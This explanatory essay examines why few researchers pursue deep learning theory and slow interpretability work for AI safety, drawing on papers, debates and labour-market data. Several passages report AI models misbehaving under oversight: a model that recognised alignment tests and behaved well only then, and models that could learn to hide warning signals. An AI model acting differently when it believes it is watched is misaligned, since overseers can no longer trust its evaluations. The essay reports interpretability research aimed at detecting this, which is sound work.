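Simon does not defend the old programme, which he told Imbue amounted to a formal version of Occam's razor. He expects no comparable end-to-end theory of deep learning for a while. He and his co-authors, many of them just out of their PhDs, worked out their alternative at a retreat. They began by listing advice for young researchers, then noticed that each item was supported by some successes. The items became the five lines of evidence in their 2026 paper: solvable models, limits, empirical laws, a theory of training settings, and behaviour that many different networks share.

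The best-known solvable model is a deep network without any nonlinear steps. It can only compute linear functions, but its training is still nonlinear, and under simplifying assumptions the task splits into separate components. If $s$ is the true strength of a component and $a$ is how much of it a two-layer network has learned, then in suitable units of time

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

Learning is slow at first, then fast, and levels off when $a$ reaches $s$. Starting from $a = 0.001$, a component of strength 2 is half learned at time 1.9, and a component of strength 1 at time 3.5, so the network learns strong patterns before weak ones. Realistic networks also tend to learn simple functions before complex ones, which may partly explain why they generalise.

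Theorists can simplify a network that is too complicated to solve exactly by letting its width, the number of neurons in each layer, go to infinity. The field took some years to see that there are two ways to do this. Dividing the network's output by the square root of its width produces a "lazy" network, whose internal features barely change during training. The mathematics is beautiful, but it leaves out the feature learning that happens in real networks. Dividing by the width itself makes the weights move further, so the network learns features.

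Some of the empirical laws already have partial explanations. Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. When gradient descent uses the whole dataset at every step, sharpness usually climbs and then hovers near $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In a quadratic bowl with curvature $k$, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta k$, so the steps overshoot by more each time if $k$ is greater than $2/\eta$. Theorists can now also explain why training hovers at this limit instead of diverging, but they have no quantitative explanation of why sharpness climbs in realistic networks.

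A single theory can cover different neural networks only if they have something in common. The evidence that they do is striking but harder to interpret. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. The internal representations of language and vision models also seem to grow more alike as the models improve, though how alike they look depends heavily on how similarity is measured.

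Simon and colleagues also answer the usual objections. To the complaint that decades of work should have produced a theory by now, they reply that successful deep learning is recent, that some of the phenomena a theory could explain were discovered only in the last few years of scaling, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. They answer sceptics who say the models that theorists understand are far too primitive to help explain a chatbot by arguing that a theory of one small part can be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole. To those who want a theory of data instead, they reply that the field needs both. They also respond to people who expect AI to work out the theory before humans do, an argument that belongs with the possible remedies for the shortage.

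These replies make a theory seem possible. They are less convincing on whether it will be useful, a point for which the paper relies heavily on one example.

### Tuning a large network on a small one

Engineers must choose settings such as the learning rate before training a network. They can try many values on a small network, but the best one is often wrong for a large network. In one test in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Greg Yang and colleagues, the best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten as the network's width went from 256 to 8,192. Their solution is a set of scaling rules called maximal update parametrisation, or µP.

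They explain the problem with a tiny network that has one input, $n$ hidden neurons and no nonlinear steps. Its first-layer weights form a list $u$ and its second-layer weights a list $v$, and for an input of 1 the output is $v \cdot u$, the sum of the products $v_iu_i$. In the standard setup, each $u_i$ starts at a random value of typical size 1, and each $v_i$ at a value of typical size $1/\sqrt{n}$. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds $\theta u$ to $v$ and $\theta v$ to $u$, where $\theta$ is a number that depends on the error. The new output is

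$$(v+\theta u)\cdot(u+\theta v) = v\cdot u + \theta\,(u\cdot u) + \theta\,(v\cdot v) + \theta^2\,(u\cdot v)$$

The term $u \cdot u$ is the sum of $n$ numbers of average size 1, so it is about $n$, while $v \cdot v$ is about 1. A single step therefore changes the output by roughly $(n+1)\theta$, which grows with the width of the network.

Dividing the learning rate by $n$ keeps the output under control, but each first-layer weight then moves by only about $\theta/n^{1.5}$. At a width of 8,192 this is roughly a millionth of $\theta$, so the first layer practically stops learning.

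µP uses a learning rate of $n$ for the first layer and $1/n$ for the second. It also starts the second-layer weights smaller, at a typical size of $1/n$. The output then changes by $\theta(u\cdot u)/n + \theta n(v\cdot v)$, which is about $2\theta$ at any width, and each first-layer weight moves by about $\theta$.

| Width | Change in output, standard | Change in output, µP |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | about 129θ | about 2θ |
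| 8,192 | about 8,193θ | about 2θ |

Since a step now has about the same effect at every width, a learning rate that suits a narrow network should also suit a wide one. In Yang's experiments, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at width 8,192.

The most impressive test used a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 6.7 billion parameters. Yang's group tuned a copy 168 times smaller and used the same settings for the full-size model. The tuning took 7% as much computation as the main training run. The full-size model did better overall than the published 6.7-billion-parameter model and about as well as one with 13 billion. The comparison was not entirely clean, because the group mistakenly used a different attention mechanism when they retrained the original as a check, and numerical problems forced them to train their own model at higher precision.

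µP also has limits. It doesn't tell engineers how to set regularisation, which depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model, and carrying settings over to deeper networks works less reliably. There is a theoretical gap as well. The best learning rate has to settle down at a small width, or the small network would be a poor guide. The network's performance must not settle down, or there would be no point in building the large one. In practice both conditions hold, but *Tensor Programs V* leaves the reason as a puzzle. According to Simon and colleagues, later work suggests that a few properties of the network stabilise early and largely determine the best settings.

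### Useful for what?

Simon says in the Imbue interview that companies used µP a lot "around the GPT-4, GPT-5 era", and that it has since become part of how people think about scaling. Chan, however, reports in *Quick Paper Review* that deep learning engineers have told him academic theories of this kind have not been useful in practice for large language models. He grants that µP is an exception, but says people could have found it by experiment or from a toy model like the one above. Neither man cites documents to support his account. Both could be right if engineers use the scaling rules without thinking of them as theory.

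Chan's broader complaint is that learning mechanics has mostly led to further work in the same field, explaining things people already knew. He gives the toy models of superposition as a counterexample. Interpretability researchers derived sparse autoencoders from them, a family of tools that split a network's activity into separate features. Chan says at least one leading AI company uses versions of these tools in production.

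A commenter argued that if sophisticated theory explains so little about the best language models, then the important complexity is probably in the data, and that it took good theory to show this. Chan replied that theorists had sophisticated tools in 2016 too, and that the random-label experiment had already shown that an explanation must refer to what the network is learning. He also saw no reason why a theory of data would be more useful than the theory it was meant to replace. Chan's argument is stronger here, because the failure of one theory is weak evidence that another will succeed.

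The closest thing to a success for interpretability concerns modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Interpretability researchers analyzed small networks trained on this task and found that they represent numbers as waves of various frequencies. Kunin says that he and Simon have since proved, within their own framework, why these features emerge. Chan could object that this proof, too, explains something already known. Kunin hopes that methods developed on problems with known answers will carry over to problems where nobody knows which features to expect.

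A few days after his review, Chan partly changed his mind. Posting as LawrenceC, he wrote that he had judged the work on infinite width mainly by the lazy limit and had credited µP to Yang's individual genius. He had missed earlier research at Google Brain on how signals travel through random networks, which Yang had built on. Chan now sees a tradition that has made cumulative progress and produced predictions that held up in practice. He still thinks nobody has explained why large networks generalise or which features they will learn.

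One of Chan's readers had looked up µP and found it interesting, but could not see it leading to any deep understanding relevant to safety. Chan agreed that the main safety application of theory is probably something else, and said he had mentioned µP only because it disproves the claim that theory has no successes.

Another reader asked whether singular learning theory had already explained generalisation. A defender of the theory said it had not, and that it shows only that an idealised Bayesian learner with a very large model need not generalise badly, which doesn't explain why real training works. A critic questioned even the idealised account. The theory compares solutions by their fit to the data and by the term $\lambda \ln n$, and ignores terms that matter less as the number of examples $n$ grows. The critic found this an odd way to study learning from little data. The defender replied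 that such approximations are common and highly successful in applied mathematics, and that only experiments can show when they are valid. The critic answered that theory could help to show this too, and guessed that networks with far more parameters than examples generalise correctly before $n$ is large enough to justify the approximation. The disagreement gives newcomers a well-defined problem to work on, but it also shows that the theory most closely tied to AI safety has not yet explained why trained networks generalise.

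### How much doubt can explain

Academic theorists saw the same failures as AI safety researchers, yet their field has grown, so doubt about whether a theory of deep learning is possible cannot be the whole reason so few people work on it for AI safety. Academics can study deep learning out of curiosity or to improve engineering, and µP is a respectable result for both purposes. Researchers who want to reduce the risks of AI need the theory to help with safety, where it has achieved much less. This difference could explain much of the contrast between the two communities, even if they are equally skilled at mathematics.

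Doubt about theory could also explain some of the missing jobs. A funder who expects nothing from theory will not pay for a ten-year post, and the theorist who would have taken it then appears to have left for lack of money. Other people's doubts may also partly explain why the researcher who wrote the 2023 post on a mathematical theory of interpretability lacked colleagues and secure funding.

Nobody has surveyed the people who stayed away, so any ranking of their reasons is a judgement. Among people who already work on AI safety, doubt that theory is useful probably matters more than lack of skill, since many of them considered theory and decided against it. Doubt matters less among mathematicians and physicists outside the field, who may never have considered whether theory is useful for AI safety. For people with other job offers, the effects of doubt and money are hard to separate, because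 a good salary is more tempting to someone who already suspects that the research will fail.

Some of the doubt may be easy to remove. Chan revised his opinion after a few days of reading and conversation. When mathematically inclined newcomers asked him what to study, he used to shrug and suggest computation in superposition or singular learning theory. He now plans to first suggest mean-field theory, the study of wide networks that learn features, and the work that led to µP.

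## Why is slow interpretability work hard to stay with?

A physicist might take Chan's advice, learn mean-field theory and find a job applying it to interpretability. Even if she thinks the theory could help and the pay is good enough, she may give up after a year or two because of the work itself and the people around it.

### Proofs and moving targets

Rigorous mathematics requires finding a correct statement and a correct proof of it, and both are slow. *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability* observes that people notice new things about neural networks much faster than anyone can do either. Mathematicians therefore tend to react to these findings by adding rigour to a known result or building a narrow model of one effect. Engineering practice also keeps changing while they work. A theorem that covers only this year's architecture may soon be obsolete, but one that covers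 every architecture may be too weak to use, so it is hard to choose how general a theorem should be.

Daniel Tan gave a similar reason for leaving mechanistic interpretability. AI systems now come with tools, scaffolding and extra computation when they run, but interpretability researchers still study individual transformers, so the models they study look less and less like the systems companies deploy. Tan was frustrated to be leaving just as the subject was about to get interesting.

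The 2023 author's case for patience rests on algebraic topology, which attaches algebra to shapes. Its basic ideas are intuitive. For example, a shape can have room for a sphere but not for the ball inside it. One dimension down, a triangle made of wire contains a loop but not the disc that the loop surrounds. To make this precise, a student has to start with bookkeeping that seems to have nothing to do with holes, such as defining the boundary of a triangle so that it respects the order of the corners. With corners $a$, $b$ and $c$, the boundary of the filled triangle is

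$$\partial[a,b,c] = [b,c] - [a,c] + [a,b]$$

The minus sign reverses an edge, so the right-hand side is a trip from $a$ to $b$ to $c$ and back to $a$. The boundary of a single edge is its end minus its start. Applying this to the whole trip gives

$$(c-b) - (c-a) + (b-a) = 0$$

which confirms that the trip has no loose ends. In the filled triangle, the loop is the boundary of a face. In the wire triangle the loop is still there, but there is no face for it to bound. A hole is therefore a closed loop that isn't the boundary of anything.

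The author calls learning this material "a slow and alienating process". But the definition turns finding holes into a linear algebra problem, and with the right generalisation it works on shapes in a thousand dimensions, which nobody can picture.

If interpretability is similar, its early theory will not look like the questions people care about. For example, a theorem about how a toy network stores features looks little like an audit for deception. The author thinks mathematicians should mostly follow what seems mathematically natural while keeping the overall direction in mind, and expects many of their guesses to lead nowhere. Working this way is hard for someone who joined the field to prevent a catastrophe.

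The author's other model, mathematical physics, suggests what the benefits might look like. Once physicists have a good abstract framework, they often use the right mathematical objects repeatedly in particular calculations, without proving anything. The author could not say how serious the worry is that neural networks suit mathematics less well than nature does, but *Interpretability through two lenses* offers some encouragement. Statistical mechanics, which grew out of the study of heat, has helped to explain bird flocks and financial markets, which are man-made, as neural networks are.

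Still, these examples all come from subjects where patient work succeeded. People rarely draw analogies to theories that took decades and failed, so the examples show that slow abstraction can succeed but not how often it does.

### Better scores, little knowledge

A slow project is easier to bear if the researcher can see that it is getting somewhere. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders without being able to tell. A sparse autoencoder approximates a network's internal activity $x$ as a sum of directions,

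$$x \approx f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + \dots + f_kd_k$$

where almost all of the numbers $f_i$ are zero for any given input and each direction $d_i$ should be one meaningful feature. Researchers scored their designs by how little error the approximation caused for a given number of nonzero terms.

The team found designs with better scores, but it explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind, December 2025) that it was unclear what a lower error meant unless the error was zero. Suppose a network keeps 95% of its performance when the approximation replaces its real activity, and a new design raises this to 97%. An auditor who wants to know whether the network is deceiving its users still can't tell whether the missing 3% is irrelevant or contains the deception.

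The Google DeepMind team learned more when it made predictions that could fail. It had expected classifiers built from a few sparse autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary classifiers, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for. The team gave them a lower priority and now believes it would have made much faster progress if it had tested such predictions from the start.

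In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, from the same month, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, disagrees that ambitious work lacks feedback. The author describes a test in which researchers disable everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the network can still do the task. A well-known circuit from 2022 needed more than two dozen attention heads, with over 1,500 channels in total, to explain one simple behaviour, and it left out a whole class of layers. OpenAI's newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, and they pass a slightly stricter test.

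This is real progress, although the comparison favours the newer work because OpenAI's researchers trained new networks to be easy to interpret instead of explaining existing ones. The author also reports that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised, so researchers have to use weaker tests to compare them.

### What colleagues can see

Because of those weaker tests, a researcher who holds a circuit to a higher standard may work much harder for a result that looks no more impressive than the previous paper's. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* says that nobody wants to write that paper. It proposes that the field value rigour more, which a single researcher cannot bring about.

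Interpretability researchers have to defend their field to other AI researchers. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) describes reactions that range from scepticism to dismissal. He wants deeper theory, but he also wants methods with a clear path from analysis to a better model, and he admits that this could narrow the field. A young theorist can spend years deepening the theory without producing such a method.

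The same pressure affects hiring. Finishing projects is the easiest way for newcomers to show the independence that safety organisations look for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to aim for a good signal within two weeks of whether a direction is working, and to extend an exploration only once if they have found no concrete test for it. It suggests that people who go through several rounds without validating anything consider more focused work. It allows more time for research with slower feedback, but sets a higher standard for projects on toy models, which much of deep learning theory studies, because the toy models' quirks may not carry over to leading models.

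This advice is sensible for experiments but could be ruinous for a proof, since two weeks may not be enough to find the right statement to prove. The team says a small group at Anthropic, led by Jack Lindsey, has done very well with freer exploration, but expects that the reasons for relaxing its rules there won't apply to many readers. All this is advice and testimony, not hiring records, so it shows what a newcomer will hear from some of the field's most influential people, but not how many jobs people have lost by doing slow work.

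### The clock

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years. He also wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He used the gap between these dates to argue for more work on interpretability, but it could easily discourage a researcher from starting a ten-year project.

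To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that very capable AI has the same chance of arriving each year, and that a project is worthless unless it is finished before that AI arrives.

| Chance of arrival each year | Two-year project finishes in time | Ten-year project finishes in time | How much more valuable the longer project must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 60% | 1.5 times |
| 15% | 72% | 20% | 3.7 times |
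| 30% | 49% | 3% | 17 times |

Somebody who expects a good theory to be twice as valuable as a quick result should choose the theory at 5% a year but the quick result at 15%, even if their skill and patience are the same in both cases.

The calculation is too harsh on theory in one respect, because a half-finished theory may still be useful. AI systems might also speed up the second half of a project. Someone can also work on theory while expecting it to arrive too late. The 2023 author calls the work "a long timelines game", a bet on the chance that powerful AI takes a long time to arrive. A few people can reasonably make that bet if others prepare for powerful AI to arrive soon.

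A Google DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five. But it says it would prefer short feedback loops even if human-level AI were twenty years away, because it thinks research progresses more slowly without them. So longer timelines alone would not persuade the team to take up slow theory.

Belief in short timelines can also lead people to leave research entirely. One reader of the team's post argued that if there is too little time to do the real work, people should try to gain more time, and encouraged interpretability researchers to consider activism and policy.

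### A crowded field with an empty corner

None of this has kept people away from interpretability as a whole. Wiblin, introducing his interview with Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, reports that the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Is Interpretability for Control or for Science*, an account of a 2025 workshop, reports that when a panel was asked how to make interpretability more interesting to other fields, one panellist joked that nobody needed convincing to join.

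In an online debate about whether commercial usefulness explains interpretability's popularity, one participant gave a simpler reason. People working on interpretability can define a project clearly, finish it and quickly find out whether it worked. The participant said that most of the research that might help to align a very powerful system offers none of this. They described working on it as soul-grinding, but thought more people should do it anyway.

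This is compatible with Google DeepMind's account of its year with sparse autoencoders, because quick results and evidence of progress are different kinds of feedback. An experimenter can train an autoencoder and have new features to look at within days, even if nobody knows whether those features bring the field closer to understanding networks. Theorists often lack even quick results, and can spend months on a statement that turns out to be false.

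Arb Research's headcounts fit this explanation, with far more people working on reverse engineering and sparse coding than on the agendas closest to theory. Interpretability as a whole may be crowded even though almost no one works on its slow, theoretical part. The claim that few people want to do "slow interpretability work" is therefore plausible only if it refers to the theoretical part.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* contains some evidence against even the narrower claim. It expects the field to have too much curiosity-driven basic science, because that is what many researchers enjoy most. If this is right, plenty of people would happily work for years without a practical goal. However, the paper finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering in particular is overcrowded, and people who enjoy studying trained networks may not enjoy proving theorems about training.

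### The ambitious and the pragmatic

The argument over how much interpretability should attempt became public at the end of 2025. In a talk on 1 December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team was disappointed with its own progress and that of others. Sparse autoencoders still left substantial errors. And when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate and hide what it did.

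Nanda's main example of the alternative comes from Anthropic. Before releasing its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the rate of bad behaviour on its existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Lindsey's group compared the network's internal activity on two contrasting prompts and took the difference as a direction $v$ representing awareness of being tested. It then subtracted some of this direction while the model ran:

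$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than this one, despite years of effort on the method. It remains possible that $v$ also contained something that caused bad behaviour, which Google DeepMind considers unlikely but worth checking.

Repairing this test did not require a full explanation of the network. The team concluded that the next person to join interpretability should usually choose a problem like this, with a measurable task that stands in for a longer-term safety goal. The team does not want ambitious work to stop, and would welcome a complex method from singular learning theory if it demonstrably worked. Asked whether it is "just giving up", the team answers "Maybe?" and adds that it feels great about its actual goal of making advanced AI go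 well.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which appeared a few days later, compares pragmatic methods to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works. The fix may last, but nobody knows when it will fail. Future systems will probably differ from current ones, so knowing why a method works is the best guide to whether it will keep working.

One critic replied that full understanding is probably impossible. Answering even one question about a network with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure changes the answer, and that takes nearly all the detail of the network. The critic also asked why the work should be called ambitious if it aims only to be more reliable than a pragmatic method. A supporter answered that pragmatic methods are limited because using a warning signal to correct a model can train the model to hide the signal, while better understanding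 might let engineers fix the cause. The supporter considered a research programme promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

Other replies defended curiosity. One of Nanda's readers doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, and feared that asking researchers to plan for impact within ten years steers them away from important discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) told how Galileo pointed an instrument with obvious military uses at the sky. A reader objected that Galileo was no idle stargazer and had hoped to settle questions he had long struggled with. Bau agreed and revised the story. The revised version suits theorists well, since they also have definite questions and no immediate use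 for the answers.

The camps have since moved closer in practice. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers must be honest about whether they are trying to understand the machine or improve a metric, but PrincInt now plans to measure both. Its *Introducing PIRAMID* announced a research division in 2026 that uses statistical physics for ambitious interpretability. The division will build artificial datasets with known structure to check whether a theory predicts, or a tool recovers, what a network learned. It will also test its tools on practical tasks such as finding hidden backdoors. Its theorists want to show within a few months that a statistic suggested by theory can predict and explain a change in a network's abilities. If they can regularly set and meet such goals, researchers doing slow work will get some of the feedback they have lacked.

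There are also signs that more outsiders would be willing to try. The NeurIPS machine-learning conference has scheduled a workshop on rigorous foundations for 11 December (Sridhar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretability as a Science*). At PrincInt's workshop in April, which brought physicists and mathematicians together with interpretability researchers, many participants said they wanted to collaborate or change direction. *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability* concludes that academics with new ideas will try new things "if presented with the right opportunities". People who accept an invitation to such a workshop are more interested than most, and expressing interest at the end of a good week doesn't commit them to anything. But many of them had arrived with only a partial idea of what AI safety research includes, so their earlier absence from the field was little evidence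 of whether they would have found the work too slow.

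## What do AI companies offer, and whom do they draw away?

A physicist who wants to change direction after such a workshop can apply to a safety group or to an AI company, which will usually pay much more. Economists have recently measured how much more AI companies pay, which researchers join them, and what those researchers publish afterwards. The results cover AI researchers in general and don't separate out deep learning theorists, so applying them to theorists takes some judgement.

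### The price of staying

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. The study used academic papers to identify people who published most often on AI or a closely related topic, then matched them to confidential Census Bureau records of their employers and quarterly earnings. Earlier research mostly used surveys or the affiliations printed on papers. Affiliations are a poor way to follow researchers into companies, because many publish much less once they get there.

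The table shows earnings at the 99th percentile, the level that only one researcher in a hundred exceeds, in 2015 dollars.

| Year | Industry | Universities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $595,000 | $301,000 | $294,000 |
| 2021 | $1,940,000 | $392,000 | $1,548,000 |

The gap grew more than fivefold in twenty years. Among scientists of all kinds, the same gap grew by 75%.

A researcher with offers from both sides has to weigh the difference in pay against everything else about the two jobs. In a simple model, she stays at the university if

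$$v_U - v_C \ge w_C - w_U$$

Here $w_C$ and $w_U$ are her yearly pay at the company and at the university. The terms $v_C$ and $v_U$ are the yearly value to her, in money, of the rest of each job, including freedom, colleagues and equipment.

In 2021, a researcher who would be at the 99th percentile of pay in either sector could earn about $1.55 million a year more in industry than in academia. If the jobs were otherwise equal, she would choose academia only if academic freedom were worth at least that much to her each year, or about $930,000 if tax took 40% of the extra pay.

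Few people face a gap this large. About 18,000 of the AI researchers in the data worked in industry between 2011 and 2021, and 1% of that is 180 people. A professor near the top of the university pay scale also won't necessarily get an offer near the top of the industry scale. To estimate what the average person gains by moving, Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left academia with similar people who changed jobs within it. Three years later, those who left earned 63% more. Someone who would otherwise earn $90,000, roughly the average for academic AI researchers in the 2010s, would gain about $57,000 a year. Many people would give that up for the freedom to choose their own research problems.

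So staying in academia could cost a theorist anything from tens of thousands of dollars to more than a million, depending on how much companies value them. Companies probably place a high value on a theorist who can help choose the settings for a hundred-million-dollar training run, but may not on one who studies the geometry of perfect solutions.

All these figures predate the current boom and leave out capital gains and unexercised stock options, which matter a great deal at a company whose value is rising quickly. Recent pay figures are mostly anecdotes about stars. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* mentions a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years. That is $62.5 million a year, more than twenty times the 99th percentile of 2021 even after adjusting for inflation, but it is a very poor guide to what a theorist just out of a PhD could expect. Axios'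 *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, from August 2026, describes enormous pay and offers that are hard to refuse but gives no amounts.

### Computers, data and timing

In the simple model, the university has to make up for lower pay with other attractions, but companies may offer more of some of those too.

Academic laboratories developed about 65% of large machine-learning models on their own in the early 2010s and less than 10% in the 2020s, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese article about AI's effects on universities. The article also reports that when Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined Google DeepMind, she said she needed the data, computing power and budget for safety research on leading models. If access to a company's computers and data were worth $200,000 a year to a researcher at the top of the scale, the university's own advantages would have to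 be worth $1.75 million to keep that researcher.

Theorists vary more than most AI researchers in how much computing power they need. Simon and colleagues recommend frequent small experiments, which a university can afford, and someone who mainly proves theorems may hardly care about a company's computers. But Yang and co-authors at Microsoft and OpenAI tested µP on a version of GPT-3. A theorist who wants to know whether a law holds in networks that large has a reason besides salary to join a company.

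Openly available models reduce this advantage, because anyone can study their parameters. One of them, Marin 32B, came from a doctoral student at Stanford whose supervisor, Sanmi Koyejo, left for Meta in July 2026.

Companies also compete with universities on freedom. Axios reports that top researchers care about influencing what gets built and being free to pursue their preferred technical approach. A company may be able to offer a few stars both, but it can take them away when its business changes, whereas a professor with tenure can keep working on an unfashionable theorem for decades.

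Researchers may lose money by postponing a company offer. Some want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies go public. Others expect their bargaining power to fall as AI systems do more of the work of developing new models. Someone who expects high pay to last only three more years would lose a third of it by spending one of those years finishing a theory project. This gives researchers a financial reason to avoid slow work, in addition to the worry that powerful AI will arrive before the work is done.

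Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has worried that new people are joining the company for the money instead of the mission, according to a source who spoke to Axios.

Some academics still turn down industry offers. One at New York University told Fortune (2025) that he had received "many" but that his university commitments came first. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, argues for staying because society may lose the expertise to govern what the companies build if professors and students all leave to join them. To recruit somebody who thinks this way, a company would have to outweigh the university job's benefits to other people as well as to the researcher.

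### How many leave

Most academic AI researchers stay in academia in any given year, but Akcigit and colleagues found that the share who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021.

Small yearly rates add up over a career. At 6.6% a year, the chance of still being in academia after ten years is

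$$(1 - 0.066)^{10} \approx 0.51$$

so about half would have left at some point. Some come back, since only about 70% of leavers were still in industry five years later. The data also count anybody who has published a paper and works at a university, which includes many doctoral students. Some of these departures are therefore people finishing a PhD and taking a job, which is quite different from a laboratory losing its professor.

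If between twenty and a hundred people work on deep learning theory for AI safety, and they leave for companies at the 2021 rates for academics, the field loses between one and seven of them a year. Losing one person would badly hurt a group of four, but the field would still grow if even ten people joined each year. The present rate may be much higher, and losing a senior person who supervises others does more harm than losing one junior researcher. Still, on these figures, a small field must have recruited few people.

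The data may miss many relevant theorists. Akcigit and colleagues classify researchers by the field they publish in most, and their list of AI fields includes machine learning and mathematical optimisation but not statistical physics. A physicist with thirty papers on magnets and five on neural networks would not count as an AI researcher. If such people are harder for companies to find, they may leave less often than the figures imply.

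### Who gets recruited

People who leave academia might have wanted a company job all along, in which case companies didn't draw them away. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) comes closest to separating what companies want from what researchers want.

One study used the online career profiles of about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. Among those with PhDs, the share working in industry three years after graduating rose from 39% for the class of 2005 to 53% for the class of 2020. The share on the tenure track, the usual route to a permanent professorship, fell from 26% to 15%. Over the same period, the share at six large companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5% to 11%. The shift was at least as sharp among graduates of the highest-ranked departments, so companies were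 not just hiring people whom universities did not want.

These trends could still reflect a change in taste. To test for demand, Miserocchi and colleagues looked at about 18,000 authors who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. ICLR publishes its reviewers' scores and decisions for both accepted and rejected papers. Chance plays a large part in whether papers with middling scores are accepted. When another leading conference had a second set of reviewers judge its papers in 2014, they rejected 60% of those that the first set had accepted.

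Accepted authors still differ from rejected authors on average, since they write better papers. The economists deal with this by giving more weight to the rejected authors who most resemble accepted ones. If people with a certain profile have a probability $p$ of acceptance, each rejected author with that profile gets the weight $p/(1-p)$. Here is how this works for 100 authors with high scores and 100 with low scores:

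| Scores | Accepted | Rejected | Weight of each rejected author | Rejected, after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Low | 10 | 90 | 1/9 | 10 |

After weighting, the two groups have the same mixture of scores, so any remaining difference in their careers is more likely to come from the decision. The economists' preferred method balances many characteristics at once, including age, education, earlier publications and earlier jobs.

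They found that acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points in the first year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. Their abstract gives the range as 2 to 6. The rise reached 9.4 points after three years for students and postdocs, but was only about 2 points for more senior academics.

A conference decision is unlikely to change how much somebody wants to work at Google, so the extra moves probably reflect how companies respond to an accepted paper, or whom the authors meet at the conference. This supports the claim that companies pull researchers in. But acceptance can also lead to academic jobs. Among women who were students or postdocs, it raised the chance of a tenure-track job by about 7 percentage points and had no lasting effect on moves to the six companies, while the men showed the opposite pattern.

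Even after weighting, the accepted papers had a slightly higher average score than the rejected ones (by 0.38 on a ten-point scale), so a little of the effect may come from better work. The six companies also do not include OpenAI or Anthropic. A student who joined either one after an accepted paper would count as not having moved to a top company, so the figures may understate the total pull of AI companies.

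Researchers who publish more papers at AI conferences before graduating are also more likely to get a first job at one of the six companies, while those who publish more in other areas of computer science are more likely to get an academic job. Deep learning theorists publish at both kinds of venue. When hiring, a company may also prefer a faster training method to a theorem, even if both appeared at the same conference.

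Older data suggest that deep learning attracts more offers than the rest of AI. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) studied moves from universities to industry between 2000 and 2020, using a Cox model, which estimates how a characteristic multiplies the rate at which people leave. In a simple version of the model, working on deep learning multiplied the rate by $e^{0.568}$, or about 1.76. With all the study's other variables included, the multiplier was only $e^{0.177}$, or about 1.19. If 3% of other AI researchers leave each year, the first estimate implies that 5.3% of deep learning researchers do, and the second implies 3.6%. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from other characteristics that deep learning researchers tend to have, rather than from the subject itself.

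Youth and citations seem to matter more. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move. Schneier on Security cites a 2025 estimate that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to leave in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The ratio compares two extremes, and it can be large even if most of the younger group stay. For example, if one in 2,000 of the veterans left, one in twenty of the younger group would.

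These findings suggest that a company is most likely to hire a theorist shortly before or after the PhD, following a successful paper or two. At that stage, a newcomer to slow interpretability work also has the fewest results and the weakest claim to a permanent job. A student with one good theory paper and no supervisor who knows about AI safety might choose a permanent company job over a two-year grant even if both paid the same.

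### Fewer papers

Researchers publish much less after moving to industry. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who left for industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year than similar people who had moved within academia, while their patents rose more than sixfold from a low base. Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who joined the six companies with people who took tenure-track jobs, and found a 57% fall in publications after five years. The fall was 46% for AI papers and 65% for other computer science papers.

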